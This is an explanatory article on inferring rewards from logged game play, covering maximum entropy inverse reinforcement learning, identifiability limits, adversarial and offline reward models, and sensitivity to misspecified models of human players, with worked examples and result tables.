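Adding up trajectories one by one is impossible in most games, because the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues use two passes instead. The first works backwards from the possible endings and adds up the exponentiated reward of everything that can follow each state, which gives the probability of each action. The second works forwards from the starting state and uses those probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each state. Both passes require a model of where each action leads.

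The paper's main test used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The researchers described the map's 300,000-plus road segments with 22 features, such as miles of fast road and the number of left turns. They fitted the feature weights on a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted routes for the other 7,403, given the start and destination. The predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route. A competing inverse reinforcement learning model, which treated each junction as a separate noisy choice, reached 77.7%. The inferred reward clearly predicted routes better than travel time alone, but most of that gain did not depend on the maximum entropy method.

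Games with dice, shuffled cards or random damage need a correction. Suppose a player can take a certain 1 point or toss a coin for 2 points or nothing. The 2008 approximation for random environments gives the certain point a weight of e¹, or 2.72, and the gamble ½e² + ½e⁰, or 4.19, so it predicts that she gambles 61% of the time, as if she had some influence over the coin. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain this bias towards risk and the later version that removes it. The later version uses *causal* entropy, which counts only the spread in the player's own choices, given what she knows when she makes them. It predicts an even split in this example because both options are worth 1 point on average.

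### What choices reveal about a reward, and what they leave open

The smallest possible case is a player who chooses between A and B ten times and picks A eight times. Under the maximum entropy model,

P(A) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Setting this to 0.8 gives r_A − r_B = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The gradient leads to the same answer:

| Reward gap, r_A − r_B | Predicted share of A | Observed minus predicted share |
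|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | +0.07 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | −0.08 |

Ten games are too few to measure the gap precisely. A standard 95% interval for the true rate at which the player picks A runs from about 49% to 94%, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 0 to 2.8. If she had picked A all ten times, no finite gap would fit best, because a larger gap would always make the record slightly more probable. In practice, programmers add a penalty on large weights to keep the estimate finite.

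Even unlimited games would not determine the *zero point* of the rewards. Rewards of 1.39 for A and 0 for B predict that she chooses A 80% of the time, but so do 11.39 and 10, or 0 and −1.39. We therefore cannot tell from the log whether she enjoys both options or dislikes both. In a longer game, adding a constant to the reward for every step leaves the predictions unchanged only if all trajectories have the same length. Otherwise, a positive constant favours long routes and a negative one favours short routes. Ziebart and colleagues could estimate a fixed penalty per road segment, equivalent to 1.4 seconds of driving, because the taxi trips varied in their number of segments.

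The *scale* of the reward is also undetermined. Suppose the player's choices depend on β times the reward, where β measures how consistently she picks the better option. The ten games then show only that β(r_A − r_B) is about 1.39. The gap between the rewards is 1.39 if β is 1, 0.69 if β is 2 and 13.9 if β is 0.1. A careful player with a mild preference therefore produces the same record as a careless player with a strong one. Maximum entropy inference sets β to 1 by convention, though people may not choose in this way at all.

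An agent that maximises only the inferred reward will behave the same at any scale, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The scale matters once a programmer adds another reward or penalty. For example, a 1-point penalty for attacking a teammate would outweigh a reward gap of 0.69 but not one of 13.9.

Rewards can also differ in shape without changing the best policy. In a game without discounting, a programmer could give 5 points for entering a room and subtract 5 for leaving it. If the game cannot start or end in that room, the two always cancel. This is an example of *potential shaping*, which Gleave and Toyer say can be ignored along with scale. They consider it more serious when two rewards fit the record equally well but lead to different actions in states that no player visited. An agent that reaches one of those states may then act on a reward for which the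 log contained no evidence.

More play on the same map cannot remove all of this ambiguity. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that the reward remains ambiguous even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. They prove that if players randomise as in the maximum entropy model, the reward can be identified up to a constant from demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, which set how much future rewards count. A researcher can't choose how far ahead players look, but many games have more than one map. If players want the same things on each map, records from several maps may be more useful than a larger number from one.

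### A classifier as the reward

The methods so far need a list of features, and most train a new policy each time the weights change. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) replaces the list with a classifier. It starts from a mathematical result about inverse reinforcement learning. If the reward can be an unrestricted function of state and action, then inferring a reward and training on it produces a policy that visits every state-action pair as often as the expert does. An algorithm can therefore try to match the expert's visit frequencies directly.

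GAIL repeats three steps. First, the agent plays some episodes. Next, a neural network called the *discriminator* learns to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the expert's, and its output D is the estimated probability that a pair came from the agent. Finally, the agent updates its policy using −ln D as the reward. The reward is 0.11 when D is 0.9 and 2.30 when D is 0.1, so the agent earns more for pairs that look like the expert's. As the agent improves, the discriminator has to find subtler differences.

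If training succeeds completely, no differences remain, so D is 0.5 everywhere and every action earns 0.69. The final discriminator is therefore useless as a reward for a new agent. Osa and colleagues conclude that GAIL cannot fully count as inverse reinforcement learning, because it does not recover the reward function. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), a later paper on related methods, notes that the learned rewards may not correspond to any true reward, although they can still make the agent's visits match the expert's. The reward also causes a problem in games that players try to finish quickly. Because −ln D is always positive, an agent can collect more reward by staying in the maze than by leaving it.

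Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using trained agents as the experts. On the harder physics tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the most difficult one, a running humanoid, it equalled the expert at every dataset size, while behaviour cloning never passed 60%. Cloning needed less data on a simple reaching task. Although GAIL needed little expert data, it had to practise a great deal, about as much as the expert had when learning from the true reward.

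Video games proved harder. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, adapted adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to them. AIRL is a relative of GAIL that builds the discriminator around an explicit reward function, so a researcher can extract the reward afterwards. The extracted reward is meant to work in changed environments, which other researchers have tested separately. One difficulty was the size of the input, since an Atari game has 28,224 numbers per state after standard preprocessing, compared with 376 for the simulated humanoid. Game rewards also tend to change abruptly, since a shot that misses by a pixel earns nothing. And experts may dodge an obstacle to the left or the right, so a crude reward model can give high reward to both and produce an agent that drives into the obstacle.

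The researchers trained on eight episodes played by an agent that had learned from the true score, not by people. The unmodified method scored some points in Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, but none in the Atari racing game Enduro. The researchers then trained the discriminator on more of the learning agent's past play, kept the average and spread of the rewards constant, and compressed the images into a few numbers.

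With these changes, the best versions came close to the expert on Catcher, mostly because of the extra past play. On Enduro they scored only some points, while the expert scored more than 400. The agents had learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars, which is what makes the game difficult. The eight expert episodes had been enough to infer only part of the reward.

### Writing rewards into a stored log

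Adversarial methods require fresh play, which a researcher with only a log does not have. The alternative is to train a reward model once on stored play, use it to fill in the missing reward column and pass the completed dataset to an offline learner. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, call their version ORIL. It needs a small set of good episodes and a large set of unknown quality, and it has three steps:

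1. Train a reward model R(s), with outputs between 0 and 1, to give high values to states from the good episodes and low values to states from the unlabelled ones.
2. Write R(s) into every step of both sets as the reward.
3. Train a policy on the result with an offline algorithm.

The basic loss in the first step is

L = E_good[−ln R(s)] + E_unlabelled[−ln(1 − R(s))]

With plenty of data, the R(s) that minimises this loss is the state's frequency in the good episodes divided by the sum of its frequencies in the two sets. Suppose all episodes are equally long, and every good episode and a quarter of the unlabelled ones pass through a certain winning position once. That position gets a reward of 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. The starting position, which occurs in every episode, gets 0.5, and a position that occurs only in failures gets 0. If all the unlabelled players had also won, the winning position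 would get 0.5, the same as the starting position. The reward therefore depends on the quality of the unlabelled play as well as that of the demonstrations.

A large network trained on few good episodes can also memorise them, giving 1 to the states in those episodes and 0 to everything else, including successes in the unlabelled set. The main version of Żołna and colleagues' method counters this with *positive-unlabelled learning*, which adjusts the loss to account for successes that are probably among the unlabelled episodes. Another version prevents the model from distinguishing good episodes from unlabelled ones by their first ten observations, which come before any progress on the task. Both versions train the reward model on only half of the unlabelled episodes, so that some of the episodes it scores are new to it.

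The tests used a simulated robot arm that moved objects in a basket. Each of four tasks had 8,000 logged episodes, about a quarter of them successful. The researchers used the true rewards to select between 161 and 298 successful episodes as demonstrations, then deleted the rewards. The scores below are average returns. "Fixed labels" means a reward of 1 for every step in a demonstration and 0 for every other step, with no reward model.

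| Task | Cloning the demonstrations | Cloning everything | Fixed labels | ORIL | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put in box | 180 | 158 | 302 | 305 | 325 |
| Insertion | 139 | 146 | 100 | 260 | 302 |
| Slide | 181 | 103 | 58 | 214 | 312 |
| Stack banana | 129 | 210 | 208 | 257 | 300 |

ORIL did better than both kinds of cloning on all four tasks, though on the sliding task it scored well below training with true rewards. Fixed labels did nearly as well as ORIL at putting objects in the box but worse than either kind of cloning on two other tasks, so the reward model's ability to generalise mattered. On nine other control tasks, ORIL was best on five, about equal to cloning everything on three and behind on one. The researchers also added poor episodes to four of these datasets. On a walking task, the score for cloning fell by 37% and ORIL's rose by 1%, but on a running task both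 fell by about a quarter.

ORIL treats a whole demonstration as good, although a player who wins at the end may have spent most of the episode getting into position. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) instead labels each demonstration 0 up to a chosen time step and 1 after it, and labels all other play 0. It then splits the data in half, trains a reward model on each half and uses each model to relabel the other half. The new labels are used to train the next pair of models, and the process repeats. The initial cut-off is the same for every episode, but relabelling can move the labels towards the moments that look like success.

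On the same four robot tasks, with 181 to 371 demonstrations each, this method was consistently among the best that used only a list of successful episodes. Cloning reached between a third and two thirds of the score obtained with true rewards. The researchers also tried more detailed labels, marking success at every step of just 16 to 47 episodes per task. The two approaches worked about equally well when there were enough demonstrations. A game log that records who won each match already contains a crude list of successes, but someone would have to go through the footage to add step-by-step labels. Konyushkova and colleagues also found that imperfect reward models could still produce useful policies.

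A reward model can do without the unlabelled play. Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, reward what experts do often. Their method relies on the *successor representation*, a list of how often a player who starts in a given state can expect to visit every other state, with later visits discounted. *Reinforcement Learning* illustrates it with a maze in which a state on the route to the goal has an entry of 1.0 for one nearby state and 0.66 for one further along. SR-Reward keeps such a list for features of the state and the action, and learns it from consecutive steps in the log:

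M(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ M(s′, a′)

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The reward is the square root of the sum of the list's squared entries. Azad and colleagues interpret it as measuring how often the expert visits a state and action, but it also depends on how much play follows. If an expert walks a single path of four distinct steps, with one feature per step and γ = 0.9, the exact reward is 1.73 for the first step and 1 for the last. An agent trained on this reward is rewarded for being on the expert's path, but the reward may be a poor measure of how near the agent is to the goal.

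Neural networks can assign high rewards to situations absent from their training data. To prevent this, the method adds random noise to recorded states and actions and trains the network to give the altered pairs lower rewards the further they are from the originals. The correction works only near the demonstrations, so Azad and colleagues recommend the reward for offline training, where the agent has little chance to move far from them.

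The researchers compared the learned reward with cloning and with the true reward, where there was one. The table shows some results for one of their two offline algorithms. On the first four tasks, a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

| Task | Cloning | True reward | SR-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 71 | 84 | 74 |
| Opening a door | 77 | 78 | 104 |
| Hammering | 114 | 71 | 117 |
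| Moving a ball | 93 | 81 | 91 |
| Stacking cubes | 51 | None recorded | 71 |
| Turning a tap | 20 | None recorded | 52 |

On walking and similar tasks, the learned reward offered little or no advantage over cloning. Its largest gains came in turning a tap and opening a door, followed by stacking cubes. In the hammering task, agents trained on the true reward did much worse than cloning, so part of SR-Reward's lead over the true reward probably reflects the algorithm's trouble with that particular reward. During training, the researchers also repeatedly tested the agents in the simulator and kept the version with the highest return, which would not be possible with a log alone.

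How often an action appears in the log is a reasonable guide to how good it is when all the players are experts. But ordinary players' most common actions may be bad, and SR-Reward cannot distinguish common actions from good ones. Azad and colleagues found that lower-quality data reduced performance about as much with SR-Reward as with cloning or training on the true reward.

### Separating human play from agent play

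A studio that already has a strong agent may want it to play more like people. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, propose a method called ALIGN-GAP for this purpose. The human records need no score, but the agent first trains on the game's own reward. A reward model then learns to prefer human clips of up to 64 steps to clips of the agent's play, by minimising

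L = −ln σ(R(human clip) − R(agent clip))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). This is the formula from the A-or-B example in another form. If the human clip scores 1.39 higher, the model gives an 80% probability that it is the preferred one. Methods that learn rewards from rankings of play use the same kind of loss, but in that case someone has judged which clip is better. Here the human clip wins by definition, even if the person played badly.

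Training the agent directly on this score often made it forget what it knew. Liu and colleagues made two changes. They first subtract the score that the *original* agent's actions would have received in the same states, so the agent earns reward for human habits it has not yet picked up. They then mix this calibrated score with the game's reward:

R = (1 − α) × game reward + α × calibrated score

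with α rising gradually from 0 to 1. On one running task, the agent trained directly on the reward model finished about 105 points below its target of 105, having lost nearly all its return. With both changes, it finished within 1 point.

ALIGN-GAP came closest to its target on 17 of 21 tasks, using ten episodes of target play for each. But the "human" players in the twelve movement tasks were agents trained with altered reward weights. For the nine Atari tasks, the researchers took existing recordings of an agent in training and sorted them by style of play. The results therefore show that the method can move an agent towards another style of play, but the researchers did not test it on records of human play.

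The main measure was the difference in game score between the adjusted agent and its target, which can be small even when the two play differently. In one Pac-Man task, the agent scored 2,252 before training, while the target play averaged 148. After training, the agent's score was still 134 points higher than the target's, or nearly twice the target's score.

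## How well must the players be assumed to play?

ALIGN-GAP, the last method above, ranks every human clip above the agent's, however badly the person played. Other ways of using a log require different assumptions about the players.

| Use of the log | What it assumes about the players | If the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Nothing about optimality, but their level is good enough to copy | The agent inherits their mistakes |
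| Offline reinforcement learning from logged rewards | Nothing about skill, but between them they tried what a good policy needs (coverage) | The agent has to guess the value of untried actions |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | A behavioural model that links their actions to the reward they pursue | The inferred reward treats errors as goals, or goals as errors |
| Ranking methods | Someone can put their episodes in a rough order of quality | The reward model learns to prefer worse play |

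Suppose 100 beginners play the maze and 90 of them wander until time runs out. A clone trained on all 100 games will mostly wander too. Offline reinforcement learning can learn from the ten who reached the exit, because the logged points show that they did better. A ranking method needs only a person's judgment that those ten games were better than the rest. Inverse reinforcement learning uses neither points nor a ranking, so the analyst must decide beforehand whether the other 90 players were lost or wandered because they enjoyed it.

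### Three behavioural models

The analyst decides how well players are assumed to play by choosing a behavioural model. Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms use exact optimality, Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023). Exact optimality and Boltzmann rationality both rely on Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and playing perfectly afterwards.

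Under *exact optimality*, the player only takes actions with the highest Q*, so even her accidental actions are treated as optimal. If she takes the exit in 99 games and accidentally walks past it in one, the only rewards consistent with her play make the two actions equally good.

Under *Boltzmann rationality*, she can make mistakes, but costly ones are rarer:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β again measures how consistently she picks the better option. With β = 1 and two options, she picks the worse one 27% of the time if it is worth 1 point less, and 0.7% of the time if it is worth 5 points less.

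Under *maximum causal entropy*, she maximises her reward plus a bonus for varying her choices:

E[Σ γᵗ (rₜ + α H(π(· | sₜ)))]

Here H is the entropy, or spread, of her choice in state sₜ, and α sets the size of the bonus. With α and β both 1, this model and Boltzmann rationality make the same prediction for a single choice, but they differ when one choice leads to another. Suppose the left door leads to one chest worth 3 points, and the right door leads to ten chests worth 2 points each. The player may open one chest, and there is no discounting. If the player went left 73% of the time, an analyst would infer a difference in value between the left chest and each of the others, which the table's last column gives for each model.

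| Model | Predicted share going left | Gap inferred from 73% going left |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | 100% | 0 |
| Boltzmann rationality, β = 1 | 73% | 1 |
| Maximum causal entropy, α = 1 | 21% | 3.3 |

The maximum causal entropy player usually chooses the right-hand door because it gives her ten ways to vary her play. An analyst who assumes this model has to make the left-hand chest much more valuable to explain why a player prefers that door. Depending on which of the three player models the analyst assumes, she will infer a different reward from the same record.

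None of these models describes people exactly. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 work by Orsini and colleagues that found observable differences between human data and data generated under the standard assumptions.

### How people depart from the models

Models based on Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy can account for an occasional wrong button press. Errors that recur in the same place are harder to handle because they look like preferences.

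Some of these errors come from false beliefs. *Data for IRL*, a summary of a summer research project, gives the example of a person who takes a long route because she doesn't know about a shortcut. If an analyst assumes she knew, she seems to have wanted something along the long route. The analyst might dismiss one detour as a mistake, but she will take the same detour in every game, so more recordings make the false reward look more certain. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes a similar problem when ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An algorithm that assumed they were skilled pilots could conclude that they wanted to come down short of the pad.

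Inference can go wrong when the log contains more or less than the player knew. A poker player may fold a winning hand because she can't see her opponent's cards. If the log contains both hands and the analyst assumes she saw them both, all three models make folding look like a choice to lose. The log can also omit something the player knew. In another example from *Data for IRL*, a player fetches a key from one corner and uses it to open a chest in another. Without a record of whether she had the key, maximum entropy inference placed rewards along her path and failed to link the key to the chest. Maximum causal entropy handled this case much better.

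A player may also plan only a few steps ahead. Suppose she can take a coin worth 1 point now or a chest worth 5 points four steps away, but not both. If she discounts with γ = 0.5, the chest is worth only 0.31 to her, so she takes the coin. An analyst who knows the coin's value but assumes optimal play with γ = 0.99 will conclude that the chest is worth at most 1.04. Assuming Boltzmann rationality doesn't fix this error. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and the analyst has everything right except γ, the analyst will estimate the chest's value at 0.33.

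Players may also act out of habit, even when they know a better move. Someone who plays shooting games may reload after every shot even when she has plenty of ammunition left. If she does so 95 times in 100, the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 gives reloading an advantage of ln(95/5), or 2.9 points. An agent trained on that reward may reload when it should take cover.

Playing for fun causes the opposite mistake. A player who loves stunts may lose every race and still be very good at getting what she wants. All three models can describe her if the analyst includes stunts among the reward's features, but if the only features are speed and finishing position, the models have to treat her stunts as errors.

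Players also improve over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several earlier methods allow for human error but still assume a fixed policy. A log of a player's first month with a game contains many policies, and the early mistakes may be weak evidence of what the player wants.

Departures from optimal play can sometimes help the analyst. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational player stays away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so the analyst learns nothing about their values from her route. An optimistic player takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The analyst can learn from this only if he knows, or correctly guesses, that she is optimistic.

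### Can behaviour alone separate goals from errors?

The reloading habit looked like a goal and the love of stunts looked like an error. An analyst might hope to correct such mistakes by collecting more play, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of behaviour is enough. They describe a person as a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into a policy π:

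p(R) = π

The planner p contains all the player's skill, biases and mistakes. The analyst sees only the policy π and has to work out both p and the reward R. If a player always chooses A over B, each row below explains her behaviour perfectly.

| Supposed reward | Supposed planner | Her predicted choice | Choice of a competent agent given that reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 0 | Picks the highest reward | A | A |
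| A = −1, B = 0 | Picks the lowest reward | A | B |
| A = 0, B = 0 | Always picks A | A | Either |
| A = 0, B = 1 | Always picks A | A | B |

The last row can be adapted to any reward at all, because a planner that ignores the reward will produce the same behaviour regardless. The second row is an example of a more general symmetry. Define the perverse planner −p as one that treats every reward as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

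(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A planner that perfectly maximises reward R acts the same in every situation as one that perfectly minimises −R. Observing play in several environments, as Cao and colleagues propose, doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because their method assumes that the analyst already knows the behavioural model. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst knows the person's policy completely. They use an earlier theorem to show that even then, whatever an agent does, its shortfall under some reward that fits the behaviour is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

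Choosing the simplest explanation probably won't give us a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Adding two minus signs takes very little code, so R and −R are about equally simple. It also takes little code to turn any explanation into one in which the person follows her policy blindly and wants nothing. These degenerate explanations are therefore close to the simplest available. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which parts of her behaviour are biases and how strong they are.

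That last step is open to doubt, and the paper presents it as a conjecture. Human behaviour is complicated, so even the shortest program that reproduces it will be long, and that program might contain the person's actual goals and biases. But this objection doesn't remove the problem of the minus signs, which add almost nothing to a program's length.

Another objection is that physics has the same problem, since scientists can always invent a second theory with identical predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, answers that the choice between such theories makes no practical difference in physics, because either can be used for prediction. But the choice between R and −R matters greatly to an agent that will act on the reward.

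Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They argue that people must share such assumptions, since we often agree about one another's aims and mistakes. The standard behavioural models already contain some. In a one-step choice, reversing the signs of both β and the rewards leaves the Boltzmann probabilities unchanged, so an analyst who requires β to be positive assumes away the perverse explanation. For a log of ranked matches, it seems reasonable to assume that most players are trying to win. That rules out −R but leaves open whether reloading is a habit or a precaution.

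Extra data can help if it records more than the players' choices. In the paper's poker example, Alice holds a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat her only if he has the two remaining tens. He has been betting confidently, and Alice calls instead of folding. Two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand could each lead her to call. She may want Bob's money and have worked out that four tens are unlikely, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the tens.

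If Alice were a computer program, we could look at how she decided. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below half. Even then, we would have to trust that the variables meant what their names suggested. If Alice were human, we could watch her play when she already knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would usually settle the matter, but only because we assume so much about people when we interpret what we see.

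The argument matters less for some uses of a log. Every row of the table predicts the same choice, so training an agent only to copy the player doesn't require knowing which row is right. Training an agent on a logged score doesn't require it either, because the designer has already chosen that score as the reward.

### How wrong can the behavioural model be?

The analyst's assumptions about the player may be only nearly right. Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which departures from each standard model are tolerable. They assume that the analyst has unlimited data and finds a reward that reproduces the player's behaviour under the assumed model. They then ask whether this reward has the same best policies as the true one or, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

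| Assumed model | Departures that still give the right best policies | Departures that still give the right ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None, and even a correct model gives no guarantee |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, provided the best actions in each state remain the most common | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong α, and others with no simple description | A wrong α only |

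The Boltzmann result also requires the player to take every action with nonzero probability, though Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to work without this. The guarantee still holds for a clumsy player who picks the best action only 40% of the time, as long as she picks each of the others less often. But it doesn't cover the player who habitually reloads, or the one who doesn't know about the shortcut, because their most common action is a bad one.

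*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a result for a player who is slightly mistaken about her objective. If a reward close to the true one explains her behaviour, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as she does.

An error in the discount factor is more serious. Suppose an analyst assumes γ = 0.99. The record can't rule out a reward that pays 990 points for entering a room and charges 1,000 for leaving it one step later, because

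990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0

and the room makes no difference to a player with that discount factor. With γ = 0.98, the same reward makes each visit worth 990 − 980, or 10 points. Larger payments would make the discrepancy larger still. An analyst who is wrong about the discount factor by 0.01 could therefore infer a reward that is badly wrong.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) generalizes this. It measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way. If the analyst is even slightly wrong about γ or about where actions lead, none of the three models can guarantee an error below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large.

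Small errors in the observed policy can also matter. If a player chooses A over B 50.5% of the time, the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 makes A better by 0.02. At 49.5%, it makes B better by 0.02, so a difference of one percentage point reverses the ranking. The 2024 paper proves that no behavioural model can rule out large errors of this kind if it is continuous, meaning that small changes in the reward cause small changes in behaviour. Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy are both continuous.

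These examples are worst cases. In the A-or-B example, the player hardly cares which option she gets, so the reversal does her little harm. The discount example depends on large payments that almost cancel, and few people would value a room that way. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the restriction doesn't also exclude the true reward.

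Hong and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, although they also began with a negative result. They showed that in games with continuous actions, such as steering by any angle, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the player can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof uses a player whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which they consider unlikely in practice.

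They then proved that the error is limited under two further assumptions. One reward must fit the data best, and the logarithm of each action's probability must be a strongly concave function of the reward's parameters, which means that it has a single, well-defined peak. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must not make her switch to vanilla. If θ* stands for the true parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones, then

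E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here c measures how sharply the peak curves. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's action probabilities are from the player's. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error, so improving the human model is worthwhile.

The paper also gives limits on D for false beliefs and short planning, but they can be too loose to be useful. With four actions, rewards no larger than 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the limit for short planning is 400, even though D can't exceed 4.6 if the model gives every action a probability of at least 1%. The concavity assumption fails in one simple navigation problem that Hong and colleagues describe.

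Their experiments are more encouraging, because the error in the inferred reward grew with the error in the human model, without sudden jumps. In three small grid worlds, they simulated players who underestimated the role of chance or did not plan far enough ahead. In Lunar Lander, they simulated players who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning.

The test with real people used a clone trained on the recordings of the ten Lunar Lander players as the true human policy. It started with a model of near-optimal play and gradually mixed in more of the clone. The inferred reward improved as the model came closer to the clone. This was an easy case, because the only unknown was the horizontal position of the landing pad. The best models were also built from the policy they were meant to approximate, which an analyst wouldn't have.

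Skalse and Abate (2024) object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because a tiny reward and its negative have almost the same parameters but lead to opposite behaviour. They also say most real problems have more than one best-fitting reward. These objections matter most for flexible reward models, such as neural networks that score whole screens. When the unknown is one number with a clear meaning, such as the pad's position, a small error in it probably matters little in practice.

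### Learning how people play

One way to improve the behavioural model is to add known human biases, though this leaves out any that no one has identified. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists models of players who are sensitive to risk and players who discount hyperbolically, which fits human impatience better than a constant γ. It also reports that Chan and colleagues tested many models from psychology and found that wrong models could cause large errors in the reward, and that these errors shrank as the models improved.

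The alternative is to learn the behavioural model from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two algorithms for this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. The first uses tasks with known rewards to train a neural network to predict the policy a person would follow for a given reward. For a new person, it searches for the reward that makes the network reproduce her policy. The second algorithm doesn't need known rewards but assumes that people are close to optimal. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases is difficult without prior knowledge. The first algorithm also needs the person's full policy, which a log doesn't contain.

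Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, omit the planner and train a network to go directly from behaviour to reward. Their method, SRI, works as follows:

1. Collect many tasks with known rewards, each with recordings of someone attempting or indicating the task.
2. For each task, calculate the true reward in a large sample of states. These don't have to come from the recordings.
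3. Train one part of the network to summarise the recordings and another to combine that summary with a state and predict its reward, reducing the squared error.
4. Give the network recordings of a new task, then train an agent on the rewards it predicts.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone lacks information needed to infer rewards, and training examples with known rewards supply it. If people who want B keep choosing A in those examples, the network can learn to treat choosing A as a sign of wanting B.

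The researchers tested SRI on a simulated robot arm that had to move its hand or an object to a goal position. In the table, a score of 1 means the hand or object was at the goal throughout, 0 means it was on average no closer than at the start, and a negative score means it was further away. GAIL is the classifier method from the previous section.

| Task | What the demonstrations showed | Cloning | GAIL | SRI | Training on the true reward |
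|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | Circling a wrong position | −0.93 | −1.81 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Move an object | Circling a wrong position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Move an object | Gestures towards the goal | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Cloning and GAIL were unlikely to succeed here, since both imitate demonstrations, and these didn't perform the task. Unlike them, SRI had also learned from 1,280 other tasks, each with 10,000 states labelled with their true rewards. It could work with less of this data on the reaching task, scoring 0.79 with 80 tasks and 1,000 labels per task, and 0.50 with 100 labels per task.

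Consistent errors were easier to correct than random ones. When demonstrators always reached for a position offset from the goal, SRI stayed close to the best possible score, even when they reached for the goal's mirror image. Random movements lowered its score because they removed information about the goal that a consistent offset preserves. This suggests that a player's fixed habits may be less of a problem than erratic play, provided the training examples include people with the same habits.

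Schwarzer and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data, SRI approaches the best inference possible from the recordings. The proof requires a sufficiently flexible network, labelled states from everywhere the agent might go, and new recordings that resemble the training ones. In the experiments, when the labelled states omitted regions that the agent could explore, SRI could learn wrongly high rewards in some states, which the agent could exploit.

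All the demonstrations came from programs, so it is unclear how well SRI would work with people. A game studio could ask some players to pursue assigned goals, train the network on recordings of their play, and then apply it to ordinary logs. The studio would have to assume that people make the same mistakes when following instructions as when playing for themselves.

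## How does an agent train on a fixed set of these records?

Once every step in the log has a reward, most offline methods use the recorded transitions between states to estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and playing well afterwards. The agent then favours the actions with the highest estimates.

### Learning values one step at a time

The estimates start out arbitrary, and training improves them one transition at a time. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, give the standard update, which in its best-known form, Q-learning, is

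Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The bracket, called the *target*, adds the reward r to the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. The step size η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the target. If an exit gives a reward of 10 and ends the game, then with η = 0.5 an estimate that starts at 0 rises to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and approaches 10. In a large game, a neural network produces the estimates, and training reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target.

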